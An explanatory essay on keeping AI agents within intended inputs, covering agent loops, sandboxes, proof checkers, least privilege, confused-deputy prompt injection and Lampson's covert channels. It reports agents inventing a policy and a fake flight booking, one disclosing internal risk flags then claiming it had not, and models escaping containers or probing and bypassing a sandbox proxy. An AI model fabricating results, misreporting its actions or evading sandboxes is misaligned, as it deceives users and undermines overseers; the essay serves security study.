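# Can AI systems with tools or symbolic verifiers be trusted to stay within their intended inputs?

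## What counts as an AI system's input

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model produces text, and the software carries out any action specified in the text and returns the result to the model as more text. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read files, open web pages, run code or take pictures. Some systems add a symbolic verifier, a program that uses formal rules to check whether an answer meets a stated specification. The person who gives an agent a task usually has certain data in mind for it, but the agent's tools can usually reach much more. Whether people can trust such a system to use only the intended data depends first on what counts as its input.

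Suppose the owner of a firm asks an agent on her laptop to total the twelve invoices in one folder. The laptop also holds a payroll file and has a microphone and a network connection. The *intended input* is the data that whoever set the task meant the system to use for it, which here is her request and the twelve invoices. *Outside data* is anything else the agent could read or sense, including the payroll file, the sound in the room and anything it can reach over the network.

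Whether a microphone is an intended input depends on the task. If the task were to transcribe a meeting, the sound in the room would be an intended input and the invoices would not. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that runs on the same loop as a coding agent but needs sensors for its task, so new physical evidence enters the model's context on every turn.

The owner's intentions can also be unclear. If one invoice is in euros and the others are in pounds, she would presumably want the agent to look up an exchange rate, even though she never mentioned it. If another invoice has the line "less credit note, see Credits folder", she may want the agent to open that folder, or a dishonest supplier may have added the line to get the agent to open it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a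 similar case, in which an agent summarising one entry in a bug tracker finds that it depends on another entry and decides to summarise both. The mechanism is the same as in prompt injection, where an agent obeys text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. The paper distinguishes welcome cases from unwelcome ones by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. These criteria leave some cases undecided, but the payroll file is outside the intended input on any reading of the owner's request.

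### One cycle of the agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and the harness as the external system that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run stops. Write $c_t$ for the context at step $t$ and $y_t$ for the model's output. If $y_t$ requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, obtains a result $o_t$, and adds both to the end of the old context:

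$$c_{t+1} = c_t \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, o_t$$

where $\|$ means "followed by". If $y_t$ contains no tool call, the loop ends and $y_t$ is the answer.

In the invoice case, the starting context $c_0$ already holds more than the owner's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex inserts before the user's first message: a description of the sandbox, any standing instructions the harness has gathered from several places, the current working directory and the name of the user's command shell. Codex also adds definitions of the available tools. The directory path in Bolin's example contains his user name, so the context includes a fact about the user before any tool has run.

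The model's first output might request a listing of the invoice folder. The harness runs the command and appends the file names to the context, which now contains twelve names, plus the name of anything else in the folder. The next output requests the contents of the first invoice, and the harness appends those too. Only $c_0$ existed when the owner pressed Enter. Every later context depends on tool results, which depend on what the model requested after seeing earlier results. The input is therefore determined during the run, and because a model samples its output with some randomness, two runs from the same request can end up with different inputs.

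Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an everyday example. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success. Nobody could have listed the first test report as an input beforehand, because it did not exist until the agent ran the tests.

Whatever enters the context tends to stay there. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that each step of the company's Copilot command-line agent is one call to the model, which includes all earlier tool calls and results. If the payroll file enters the context at step three, it can affect every later step, including the final answer. Refusals also enter the context. According to Anthropic, when a permission rule denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports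 that it could not proceed. Depending on its wording, a refusal to open the payroll file may confirm that the file exists.

An AI system's input can also lose content during a long run. As the run nears the context limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness re-inserts with every request. Twelve invoices won't fill the context, but twelve thousand might, and the summary could then omit an opening instruction to use only the invoice folder.

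This makes it hard to specify in advance what an agent should be able to reach. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, its developer picks permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs each one (the principle of least privilege). An agent has no fixed program. If the task is to post a comment on one entry in a bug tracker, the right policy lets the agent visit that entry and write in its comment box, but blocks access to everything else in the tracker and the user's browser session. Nobody can write that policy until the task is stated. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the policy has to change while text from the first task, some of it written by strangers, is still in the context. Wiping the context would be secure, but it would discard the work so far.

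### Sandboxes and symbolic verifiers

A program that needs a file has to request it from the operating system. A sandbox is an execution environment in which the operating system refuses some requests, restricting what the code inside can read, change and contact. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation page for the feature in Codex, explains that the limits also apply to any further programs the agent starts, such as a test runner or a package installer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which covers the command shell of the coding agent Claude Code, emphasizes that the operating system enforces the boundary on the running process. The boundary therefore holds whatever command the model chose, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

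For the invoices, a tight sandbox would give the model access to one folder and no network. The model could still request the payroll file, but the request would fail. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sandbox simplifies the agent's job by removing irrelevant material from the environment the model has to reason about.

A symbolic verifier, by contrast, checks what a system produces without limiting what the system can access. The clearest example is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), the user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, and the program checks each step against a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

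In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, separate pieces of software find proofs and check them. People usually write proofs with tactics, short commands that transform the current goal into simpler ones. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, which is the full derivation spelled out, and a small program called the kernel checks the term without using the tactics. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness. The checker can be small even when the proof terms are enormous. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) discusses this property, known as the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant satisfies it if a small program can check its proofs independently, so that anyone who doubts a proof can run their own checker.

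The kernel's check does not depend on where a proof came from, so a language model can propose the proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates the format with the theorem that if $a = b$ then $b = a$, for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. A theorem-proving model receives the hypothesis and the goal, generates a step or a whole proof term, and then receives the checker's report on whether the proof has advanced. When an attempt fails in *MathlibLemma* (2026), the harness appends the failed code and the error messages to the history and prompts the model again. The verifier takes the place of a tool in the agent loop, and its verdict becomes part of the model's input.

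For the invoices, a verifier could confirm that the reported total equals the sum of the twelve amounts, but the check would also pass if the agent had opened the payroll file along the way. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes more generally that the kernel checks proofs, while people must judge whether the formal statement expresses the claim they had in mind. A proof that the total is correct is therefore not evidence of which inputs the agent used unless the formal statement also mentions them.

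### Four ways outside data gets in

The simplest way for an AI system to reach unintended inputs is through access that someone granted too widely. As of June 2026, the Anthropic sandbox by default lets a command write only to the working directory but read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. The readable files include some that hold login credentials. An owner who switched the sandbox on and changed nothing else would have protected a payroll file outside the working directory from being altered, but not from being read. The sandbox would have worked as configured, since she never restricted read access to that file. OpenAI's page on *Sandbox security* gives the general rule that code generated by an agent can reach whatever files, credentials and network its environment makes available.

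Data can also reach an agent by a path that the person who set up the task overlooked. As Bolin explains, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from other suppliers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, Claude Code's per-command sandbox does not cover built-in tools such as the file reader, which Anthropic handles through separate permission rules. Both companies document these limits, but a user can still miss them. For example, if she blocks the network for shell commands but forgets a currency converter she installed earlier, the agent can still get data from the internet through the converter.

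An AI system can also take in data through a physical signal, even if the data isn't in any file. If a colleague reads out salaries on the phone next to the laptop, and the agent has a tool that records sound, the salaries can enter the context as a transcript. A rule that blocks the payroll file doesn't prevent this. Less obvious physical signals include the time an operation takes and the power it draws. Engineers call this kind of path a side channel.

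Finally, the agent can infer outside facts from data it was allowed to read. Say one of the twelve invoices comes from the bureau that runs the firm's payroll, and it reads "fee at 2% of monthly wages: £1,840". Dividing by 0.02 gives a monthly wage bill of £92,000. The agent has opened only an invoice, but it now has a sensitive figure from the payroll file. If the owner meant to limit which files the agent could read, it stayed within its inputs. If she meant that the agent should not learn what her staff earn, the invoice she gave it already revealed part of that, and restricting access to other files would not have helped. People who set tasks seldom say whether they mean to limit the agent's sources or the facts it may learn.

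The four overlap somewhat (a microphone left on by mistake is also access granted too widely), but they are worth separating because they need different repairs. The readable payroll file needs narrower permissions, and the forgotten converter needs an inventory of every tool and where it runs. Preventing the overheard phone call may require a laptop with no working microphone. For the payroll bureau's invoice, the owner would have to change the permitted data or restrict what the agent may report.

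### Three things "trusted" can mean

Someone who trusts the agent with the invoices might believe that it is *disposed* to keep to them, so that it won't open the payroll file even though it could. Or they might believe that something *prevents* it from opening the file, so that an attempt would fail. Or they might believe that someone has *proved* a theorem that rules out every run in which payroll data reaches the agent. OpenAI distinguishes disposition from prevention when it contrasts trusting an agent's intentions with trusting that it operates inside enforced limits.

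Evidence about an agent's disposition is statistical. A tester gives the agent many tasks with the payroll file accessible and counts how often it opens the file. If the true rate were 1%, the agent would still complete 300 runs without opening the file about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so 300 clean runs make a rate above 1% unlikely but don't rule it out. Even this result applies to later tasks only if they resemble the tested ones. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise point out that training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. If a model denies improper access 99% of the time, an attacker will look for the other 1% and can use automated search to find harmless-looking inputs that make the model fail.

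Establishing that a system was prevented from reading a file takes a different investigation. An investigator has to read the configuration, try to open the payroll file from inside the sandbox, and look for tools that run outside it. 300 clean runs are not evidence that the model was unable to open the file. The investigator also has to confirm that the sandbox was running at the time. As of June 2026, if the Anthropic sandbox could not start because a component was missing, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without it. A separate setting made Claude Code refuse to start instead.

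A proof would cover all runs, including those nobody thought to test. Security theorists have defined an exact property to prove, called noninterference. But Christodorescu and colleagues hold that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, and they suspect that provable defences relying on such a component may be impossible. A more promising proof would be about the software that grants or refuses the model's requests, and would assume that the model might request anything.

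Even then, the evidence includes more than the proof. It also includes the match between the formal statement and what people meant by it, and the *trusted base*, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, includes the kernel in that base. It states that readers can trust a checked proof provided that the kernel has no soundness bugs, which are errors that let it accept something false. The Lean manual describes stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed proofs by AI systems. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean builds them, so the manual's strictest procedure builds the proof inside a sandbox and rechecks the result outside it. The manual notes that this procedure still assumes, among other things, that the sandbox is safe.

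## Permission, authority and need

Suppose the owner sets access rules on her laptop that let the invoice agent read the 4,000 files in her documents folder but not the payroll file, which she keeps elsewhere. The agent *needs* twelve of the 4,000 files for its task. Its *permission* is what the access rules explicitly allow, which includes reading all 4,000. Its *authority* is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act for it, and can exceed its permission.

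The laptop might have a backup program that runs under an administrator's account and will restore any file to whatever folder the requester chooses. The agent cannot open the payroll file, but it could ask the program to restore last night's copy to the documents folder and read it there. This would break no rule, because the agent is allowed to call the backup program and the program is allowed to read every file. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern on phones, where an app without permission to see the user's location can get it through the system settings app.

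Anyone can work out the agent's permission by reading the access rules, but working out its authority requires knowing what every program it can call will do when asked. Installing one new program can enlarge that authority without changing the rules.

The agent may also need something it isn't permitted to access. Without network access, for example, it can't look up the exchange rate for an invoice in euros. It might report this, try another route or make up a rate. Agents made things up when the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, both public bodies, tested them on office tasks. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes an agent that got an error when it tried to read a company's data-sharing policy. The agent claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed it. Blocking access keeps data out of the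 context, but the agent may still act as if it had the data.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but also to reduce the ways privileged programs could affect one another. They gave the military rule of "need to know" as an example of the principle. For the invoices, least privilege would cut the agent's permission from 4,000 files to twelve. It would also have to remove the agent's access to the backup program, or the agent could still reach the payroll file.

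Most programs have far more access than this because they inherit it from whoever starts them. If the owner launches the agent from her own account with no further restrictions, it can open whatever she can open. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*. The program has it just by running, and never has to specify which access each request relies on.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of what can go wrong when a program gets its authority from two sources. The story takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, was in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff then changed the compiler to also record statistics about its use in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To allow this,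 they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, including BILL, which held the billing records.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to destroy it by using the compiler as a deputy.

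Hardy could not blame any line of the compiler's code. The part that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but its requests to the operating system could not specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, so that a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the company had other things to protect besides files.

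### Access lists and capabilities

An *access-control list* records, for each file, who may use it and how. If Tymshare had replaced the broad licence with a list entry that let the compiler write to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. To prevent that, the operating system would have to let the compiler write statistics to STAT but not debugging output. The list can't distinguish the two cases, because both are writes to STAT by the compiler. Hardy leaves the failure of access lists as an exercise for the reader, with the hint that STAT needs protection too.

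His own solution uses *capabilities*. A capability refers to an object and carries the right to use it, and a program cannot forge one. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT from the start, and a customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write there just by knowing the file's name. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, so it could not mix up the two authorities.

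For the invoices, the owner would give the agent twelve capabilities, each for reading one file, instead of running it on her own account. She would still have to choose the twelve files. If she gave the agent a capability for the whole documents folder because it was easier, the agent could again read all 4,000 files.

Hardy had a professional stake in capabilities as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was built on them. He reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, but gives no figures. He also concedes that some systems that added capabilities on top of older mechanisms had the disadvantages of both.

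### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

Suppose the agent runs on the owner's account and can read the payroll file. A dishonest supplier adds a line to an invoice asking for the firm's wage figures, and the agent copies them from the payroll file into its reply. The supplier has no permissions on the laptop, but the agent follows the supplier's instruction using the owner's access. This attack is a prompt injection, and it closely resembles what happened at Tymshare.

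The match is imperfect because the compiler, unlike the agent, never confused data with instructions. Tymshare's customer was entitled to name an output file, and the compiler used the name as a file name. The supplier was entitled only to bill for goods, but the agent treated part of the bill as an instruction.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In a language model, the owner's request and the supplier's line are both text in a single context, and a tool request doesn't record which of them prompted it. If the agent holds only the twelve invoice capabilities, the supplier's line can't cause it to open the payroll file. But if the owner also asked it to check the payroll bureau's fee against actual wages, it needs a capability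 for the payroll file, and the supplier's line can cause it to misuse that capability. To prevent this, software outside the model would have to track where each piece of data came from, for example with labels.

Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for cases where one agent sends instructions to another, and list prompt injection through a tool's results as a separate kind of attack. Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection with programs that load extra code while they run, as web pages do. A browser can restrict a script according to the address it came from, but an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from. It also can't ignore all outside instructions, because the documentation for its tools is made up of such instructions.

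### Why least privilege is hard for agents

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say what a job needs. Ji and colleagues write this down formally. For a user's request $q$, let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent that takes an action $\tau$ escalates its privileges if

$$\tau \notin T_q$$

They acknowledge that people often don't know $T_q$ in advance. The definition is strict even when applied in hindsight. If the invoice folder contains a thirteenth file with an unclear name, the agent may have to open it to find out that it is only a price quote. The file wasn't needed to calculate the total, so opening it counts as escalation, though most people would call it careful work.

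Somebody has to turn a task given in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent's available actions may be too crude for such rules. An agent that works through a web browser clicks and types, and a rule about clicks can't allow it to comment on an entry but not delete it, because the same click does different things on different pages. They describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website. A message to post a comment looks different from a message to delete an entry, so a rule can allow one and block the other. The system needs information from the website's developers about what each message means.

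New needs also appear during the run, for example when the agent finds an invoice in euros. The owner could approve each one herself, but an agent that stops to ask about every file saves her little work. If she grants broad access at the start to avoid the questions, she gives up least privilege.

Access granted for one step often remains after the step ends. The agent may need the network for a minute to find an exchange rate, and then still have it while reading the supplier's invoice with the injected line. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a remedy. In its running example, a coding agent has to carry a change from one source file into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it needs the second file, it asks a monitor, a program that sits between the model and its tools. The monitor grants access because a contract written for the task allows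 that request. Once the tests pass, the monitor withdraws the access, and later attempts to use it fail. To decide whether a step is finished, the monitor relies on the result of a test it launched itself and disregards the model's claims.

Santos-Grueiro compared this monitor with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. The two versions matched on task success. The monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after its step had closed, while the other version allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design, since the other version had no rule against reuse. The result is evidence that a monitor can withdraw access without harming the task, but it doesn't show how often agents would reuse old access in ordinary work. The method also depends on the contract, which blocks the work if it leaves out a legitimate need and grants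 too much access if it is too broad.

Information an agent has already read stays in its context after its access is withdrawn, and it would also stay there if the agent's credential expired after one step.

### Leaks in routine tasks

Ji and colleagues assume that agents do more than a task needs only when hostile text prompts them to. The Singapore and Korea institutes tested agents without any attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes twelve tasks, six from each institute. The agents prepared for new employees to arrive, scheduled a meeting with an outside firm, answered customers about deliveries and refunds, and gave technical support. They also reported software vulnerabilities, moved configuration files into a public repository, booked flights, passed customer requests to partner firms,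 and wrote a progress report and public help pages.

The institutes gave three unnamed large models ten runs at each task. Each institute built its own test environment and ran all twelve tasks, for a planned total of 720 runs. The environments mixed sensitive material with what the task required, and nobody filtered it beforehand. For example, a departing employee's folder held useful handover notes along with passwords and health information. A fourth model played the user and graded each run against yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and some for handling data safely.

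No model met every criterion in every run. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 16.7% to 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment met them all, as did 15% to 35% in Korea's. Some failures had nothing to do with data, such as a meeting at the wrong time. On the safety criteria alone, the published counts add up to 202 fully safe runs out of 343 in Singapore and 189 out of 335 in Korea, so the agent broke at least one rule about handling data in roughly four runs out of ten.

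Most of those runs failed only some of their safety criteria. The models met between 80% and 100% of individual criteria, but small failure rates add up over a run. Singapore's own tasks had about five safety criteria each. If failures were independent, a model that met each criterion 87% of the time would meet all five in only about half its runs ($0.87^5 \approx 0.50$). One model met almost exactly 87% of individual criteria in Singapore's environment, and 55% of its runs were fully safe.

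Agents that did the task well could still act unsafely. In the delivery task, a pushy customer asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. Two models met every correctness criterion in all ten of Singapore's runs, but neither had a fully safe run. The third model met every safety criterion. In a refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, but it disclosed them in its reply and afterwards reported that it had not.

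These rates are better evidence about what agents pass on than about what they read. In the meeting task, the agent had to read internal notes about possibly suing the other firm. The safety criteria cover whom it invited and what it sent to outsiders, so an agent that read every file in the folder could still have passed. Baek and colleagues report that agents tended to gather more information than their tasks needed. They list this as a separate kind of failure but give no separate rate for it.

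The exact rates also depend on the test set-up. On Singapore's six tasks, the safest model met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. The simulated user sometimes invented details. When the booking site would not open in the flight-booking task, one agent decided it was in a test environment and made up a reservation to put in the calendar.

Human and automated graders disagreed about whether reading sensitive information is itself a violation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute described an earlier round in January 2026, with eleven tasks and a different set of models. People rechecked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the automated grader on 18% of safety judgements, compared with 6% to 7% of correctness judgements. A common cause was that the automated grader counted access to sensitive information as a violation even when the agent had disclosed nothing.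 Whether access alone is a violation depends on what the rule is meant to limit. An agent that opens a salary record it has permission to read, but doesn't need for its task, breaks a rule limiting access to necessary information but not a rule against disclosure.

In the June report, human reviewers and the automated grader agreed on 405 of 408 sampled criteria from Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 from Korea's. The institutes had refined the test design, but the tasks and models had changed too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from clearer criteria. Some of the remaining disagreements were about judgement. In one case, an agent was asked to summarise software issues while leaving out sensitive data, and it read only the issues' titles. The automated grader counted this as safe, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never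 opened the text it was supposed to redact.

### Confidential e-mail in Microsoft Copilot

A similar question about permission arose early in 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers questions from a user's e-mails, documents and chats. Companies can label messages as confidential and set policies to keep Copilot from using them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft found that a fault in its code had let Copilot's chat feature read and summarise labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The company had been tracking the problem since 21 January.

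TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, though sent replies presumably include the incoming mail they answer. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot's behaviour did not match its intended design, which excludes protected content. The first claim is plausible, because Copilot returned users' own messages to them. The policies remained intact only in the sense that they were still in place, since Copilot did not apply them in two folders.

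The labels were supposed to keep Copilot from using some data that the user could open, but in those folders they failed to do so. No attacker was involved. Copilot did not need to bypass the user's permissions, so a company that had checked only which employees could open the messages would have found nothing wrong.

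## What a sandbox separates, and what still passes through

Microsoft's confidentiality labels relied on a check in Copilot's own code, and Copilot could open the labelled messages whether or not the check worked. A sandbox puts the check in a separate component, so a fault in the agent doesn't disable it, but the separation still depends on that component working. Sandboxes restrict agents with up to four layers: rules for individual programs, containers, virtual machines and network rules.

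### The layers and what enforces them

The simplest layer is a set of rules that determine which of a program's requests the operating system refuses. The kernel, the operating system's central program, enforces these rules. (It is unrelated to the Lean kernel, which checks proofs.) A kernel flaw that let a program bypass the rules would remove this layer's protection.

Mistakes in the rules have the same effect. Course notes from Rutgers University warn that administrators are likely to misunderstand access controls and leave parts of a system vulnerable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them rests on the assumption that whoever writes the rules is competent and honest.

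A *container* gives the programs inside it their own view of the machine. SKAO's *How containers work*, a guide for engineers at a radio-telescope observatory, describes the two Linux kernel features that make this possible: namespaces, which give the container a separate set of running programs, network connections and disks, and control groups, which limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Unless someone adds the payroll file to the container, a request for it fails as if the file did not exist.

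All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can break the isolation of every container. A flaw in the container runtime, the program that sets up each container's view of the system, can do the same. Rashidi cites a flaw in a widely used runtime, since patched, that let a specially made container access the host machine's files.

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. The agent's request for the payroll file goes to the virtual machine's kernel, which manages a simulated disk that doesn't contain the file. A program that took over this kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to get out of the virtual machine.

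A virtual machine with an open network connection can still contact the same servers as any other computer. If the firm also keeps its payroll with an online service, the agent might reach it there. Network rules limit egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. A firewall or a proxy (a server that forwards approved requests) checks each destination against a list of approved ones. The firewall or proxy has to run outside the sandbox, or code inside could change the list. The layer fails if the firewall or proxy fails or if the list includes a site that passes data on to others.

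Some users rely on a weaker safeguard, a list of commands that the harness must not run. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A program can usually open a file in many ways, and a list of commands, unlike a kernel rule, must cover all of them.

### Containers inside virtual machines

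Engineers generally consider virtual machines the stronger barrier. MITRE's *MID 015*, which advises device designers, explains that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh add that a hypervisor can be much smaller than a full operating system and so easier to review, though they end the point with "right???". A small program is also more practical to verify with a formal proof. Randal (2019), in *The Ideal Versus the Real*, argues that neither the history of virtual machines and containers nor the threats they now face support the common view that virtual machines are more secure and containers perform better.

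In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) ran containers with deliberately planted weaknesses inside virtual machines. Leading models could often break out of the containers, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so at least once on every task. According to the paper, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre considers a standard container's separation generally too weak to be a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need.

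A program has to get through both barriers to reach the host. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through the container and an independent 2% chance of getting through the hypervisor, the chance of getting through both would be 0.2%. The two chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same person may have misconfigured both barriers. Following the advice also reduces speed and convenience. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest hosting companies typically use small virtual machines or similar barriers for AI workloads, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers for performance and compatibility.

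### Lampson's confinement problem

Limiting what a program can open does not control what it does with data it has legitimately received. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on her confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but might also pass it to the program's owner. Lampson asked how to prevent the program from transmitting information to anyone except the customer. He noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a claim.

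Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Imagine a bookkeeper who works on a firm's payroll in a locked office and wants to tell a friend what someone earns.

- She could leave a note in a filing cabinet that the friend opens the next day. This is a *storage channel*, a place where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Lampson's examples include a temporary file that the program lets its owner see.
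- She could send the friend, who handles the firm's bills, a bill for her work and choose the amount so that its digits match the salary. This is a *legitimate channel*, an output that the program is supposed to produce.
- She could switch a heater on and off at agreed times so that the lights flicker next door, where the friend is watching. This is a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information at all. A program can do the same by alternating between heavy and light use of a computer, because other programs on it will slow down and speed up.

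How much a legitimate channel can carry depends on how many different outputs the customer would accept. A bill in whole pounds from £1 to £1,000 has 1,000 possible values, so it carries at most

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

That is enough to reveal one salary below £100,000 to the nearest hundred pounds. Lampson's remedy, which he called *masking*, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. To mask the bill, the program's owner would publish the pricing formula and the customer would calculate the amount herself.

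A symbolic verifier can do much the same for the invoice agent. Only one total is correct, so a total that has passed the check can't also encode a salary. But if the agent also writes a covering note, checking the total doesn't restrict the note's wording, which can vary enough to encode the salary.

Masking a covert channel is less efficient because the operating system might have to slow the program down or add disk activity that serves no other purpose. Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might instead limit the channel's capacity. Even a limit of one bit per second would let through a sixteen-character password, at eight bits per character, in 128 seconds.

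According to course slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. To close them, each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure whether this was possible, because users can also tell the time from outside the system.

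Searching for bugs won't find all the covert channels either. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, if an operating system shares one processor between two programs, each program's workload can affect the other's speed. Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His three categories cover the examples he had been able to think of.

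### Sending, changing and learning

In Lampson's problem, the program is supposed to read the customer's data, and the danger is that it will send that data to someone else. The owner of the invoices worries about an earlier step, the agent reading the payroll file at all.

Suppose her sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic and prevents changes to existing files, but leaves the payroll file readable. The agent opens it, finds that a temporary worker on one invoice costs twice as much as the firm's own staff, and recommends disputing the bill. The file is unchanged and its contents never left the laptop, but the agent still used data outside its intended inputs. Restrictions on sending and changing data don't prevent this.

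The network is a partial exception. An agent normally has to send a request before a server sends anything back, so blocking outgoing traffic also prevents it from looking things up. It also means that every web lookup sends some information out. Even a search for an exchange rate reveals to the search company that someone is interested in euros. An agent following an instruction injected by a dishonest supplier could put wage figures in the search terms.

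The most reliable way to keep an agent from reading a file is to leave the file out of the sandbox. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a system for testing agents, puts the documents for a task into a fresh container but keeps the reference answers and grading tools elsewhere while the agent works. This is practical for files because someone can list them, but it is much harder to withhold facts about the sandbox itself, such as whose machine it runs on and how it connects to other services.

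### What an agent learned from inside a sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated this problem on its own research platform in 2026 and described the experiment in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and prompted it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first they blocked all external network access, except through internal proxies that connected the agent to language models.

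The agent found the institute's name in the network settings and in certificates, the files that servers use to prove their identity. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings. It also worked out which cloud provider and hardware the institute was using, and how the institute routed its requests to the models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

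Much of this information was probably in the sandbox because the container needed network settings to connect to anything and the agent needed its configuration files to run. The model names look more like a failure of least privilege, since the agent had to call a model but presumably didn't need a list of the others.

After each round, the researchers tried to strengthen the sandbox, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. One fix was a proxy that hid the institute's internal addresses and gave the agent dummy access keys. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and identified the institute from those services' certificates. Either the researchers had allowed some external connections by then or their block was incomplete. Either way, the proxy could hide the institute's name only while the agent had no way around it.

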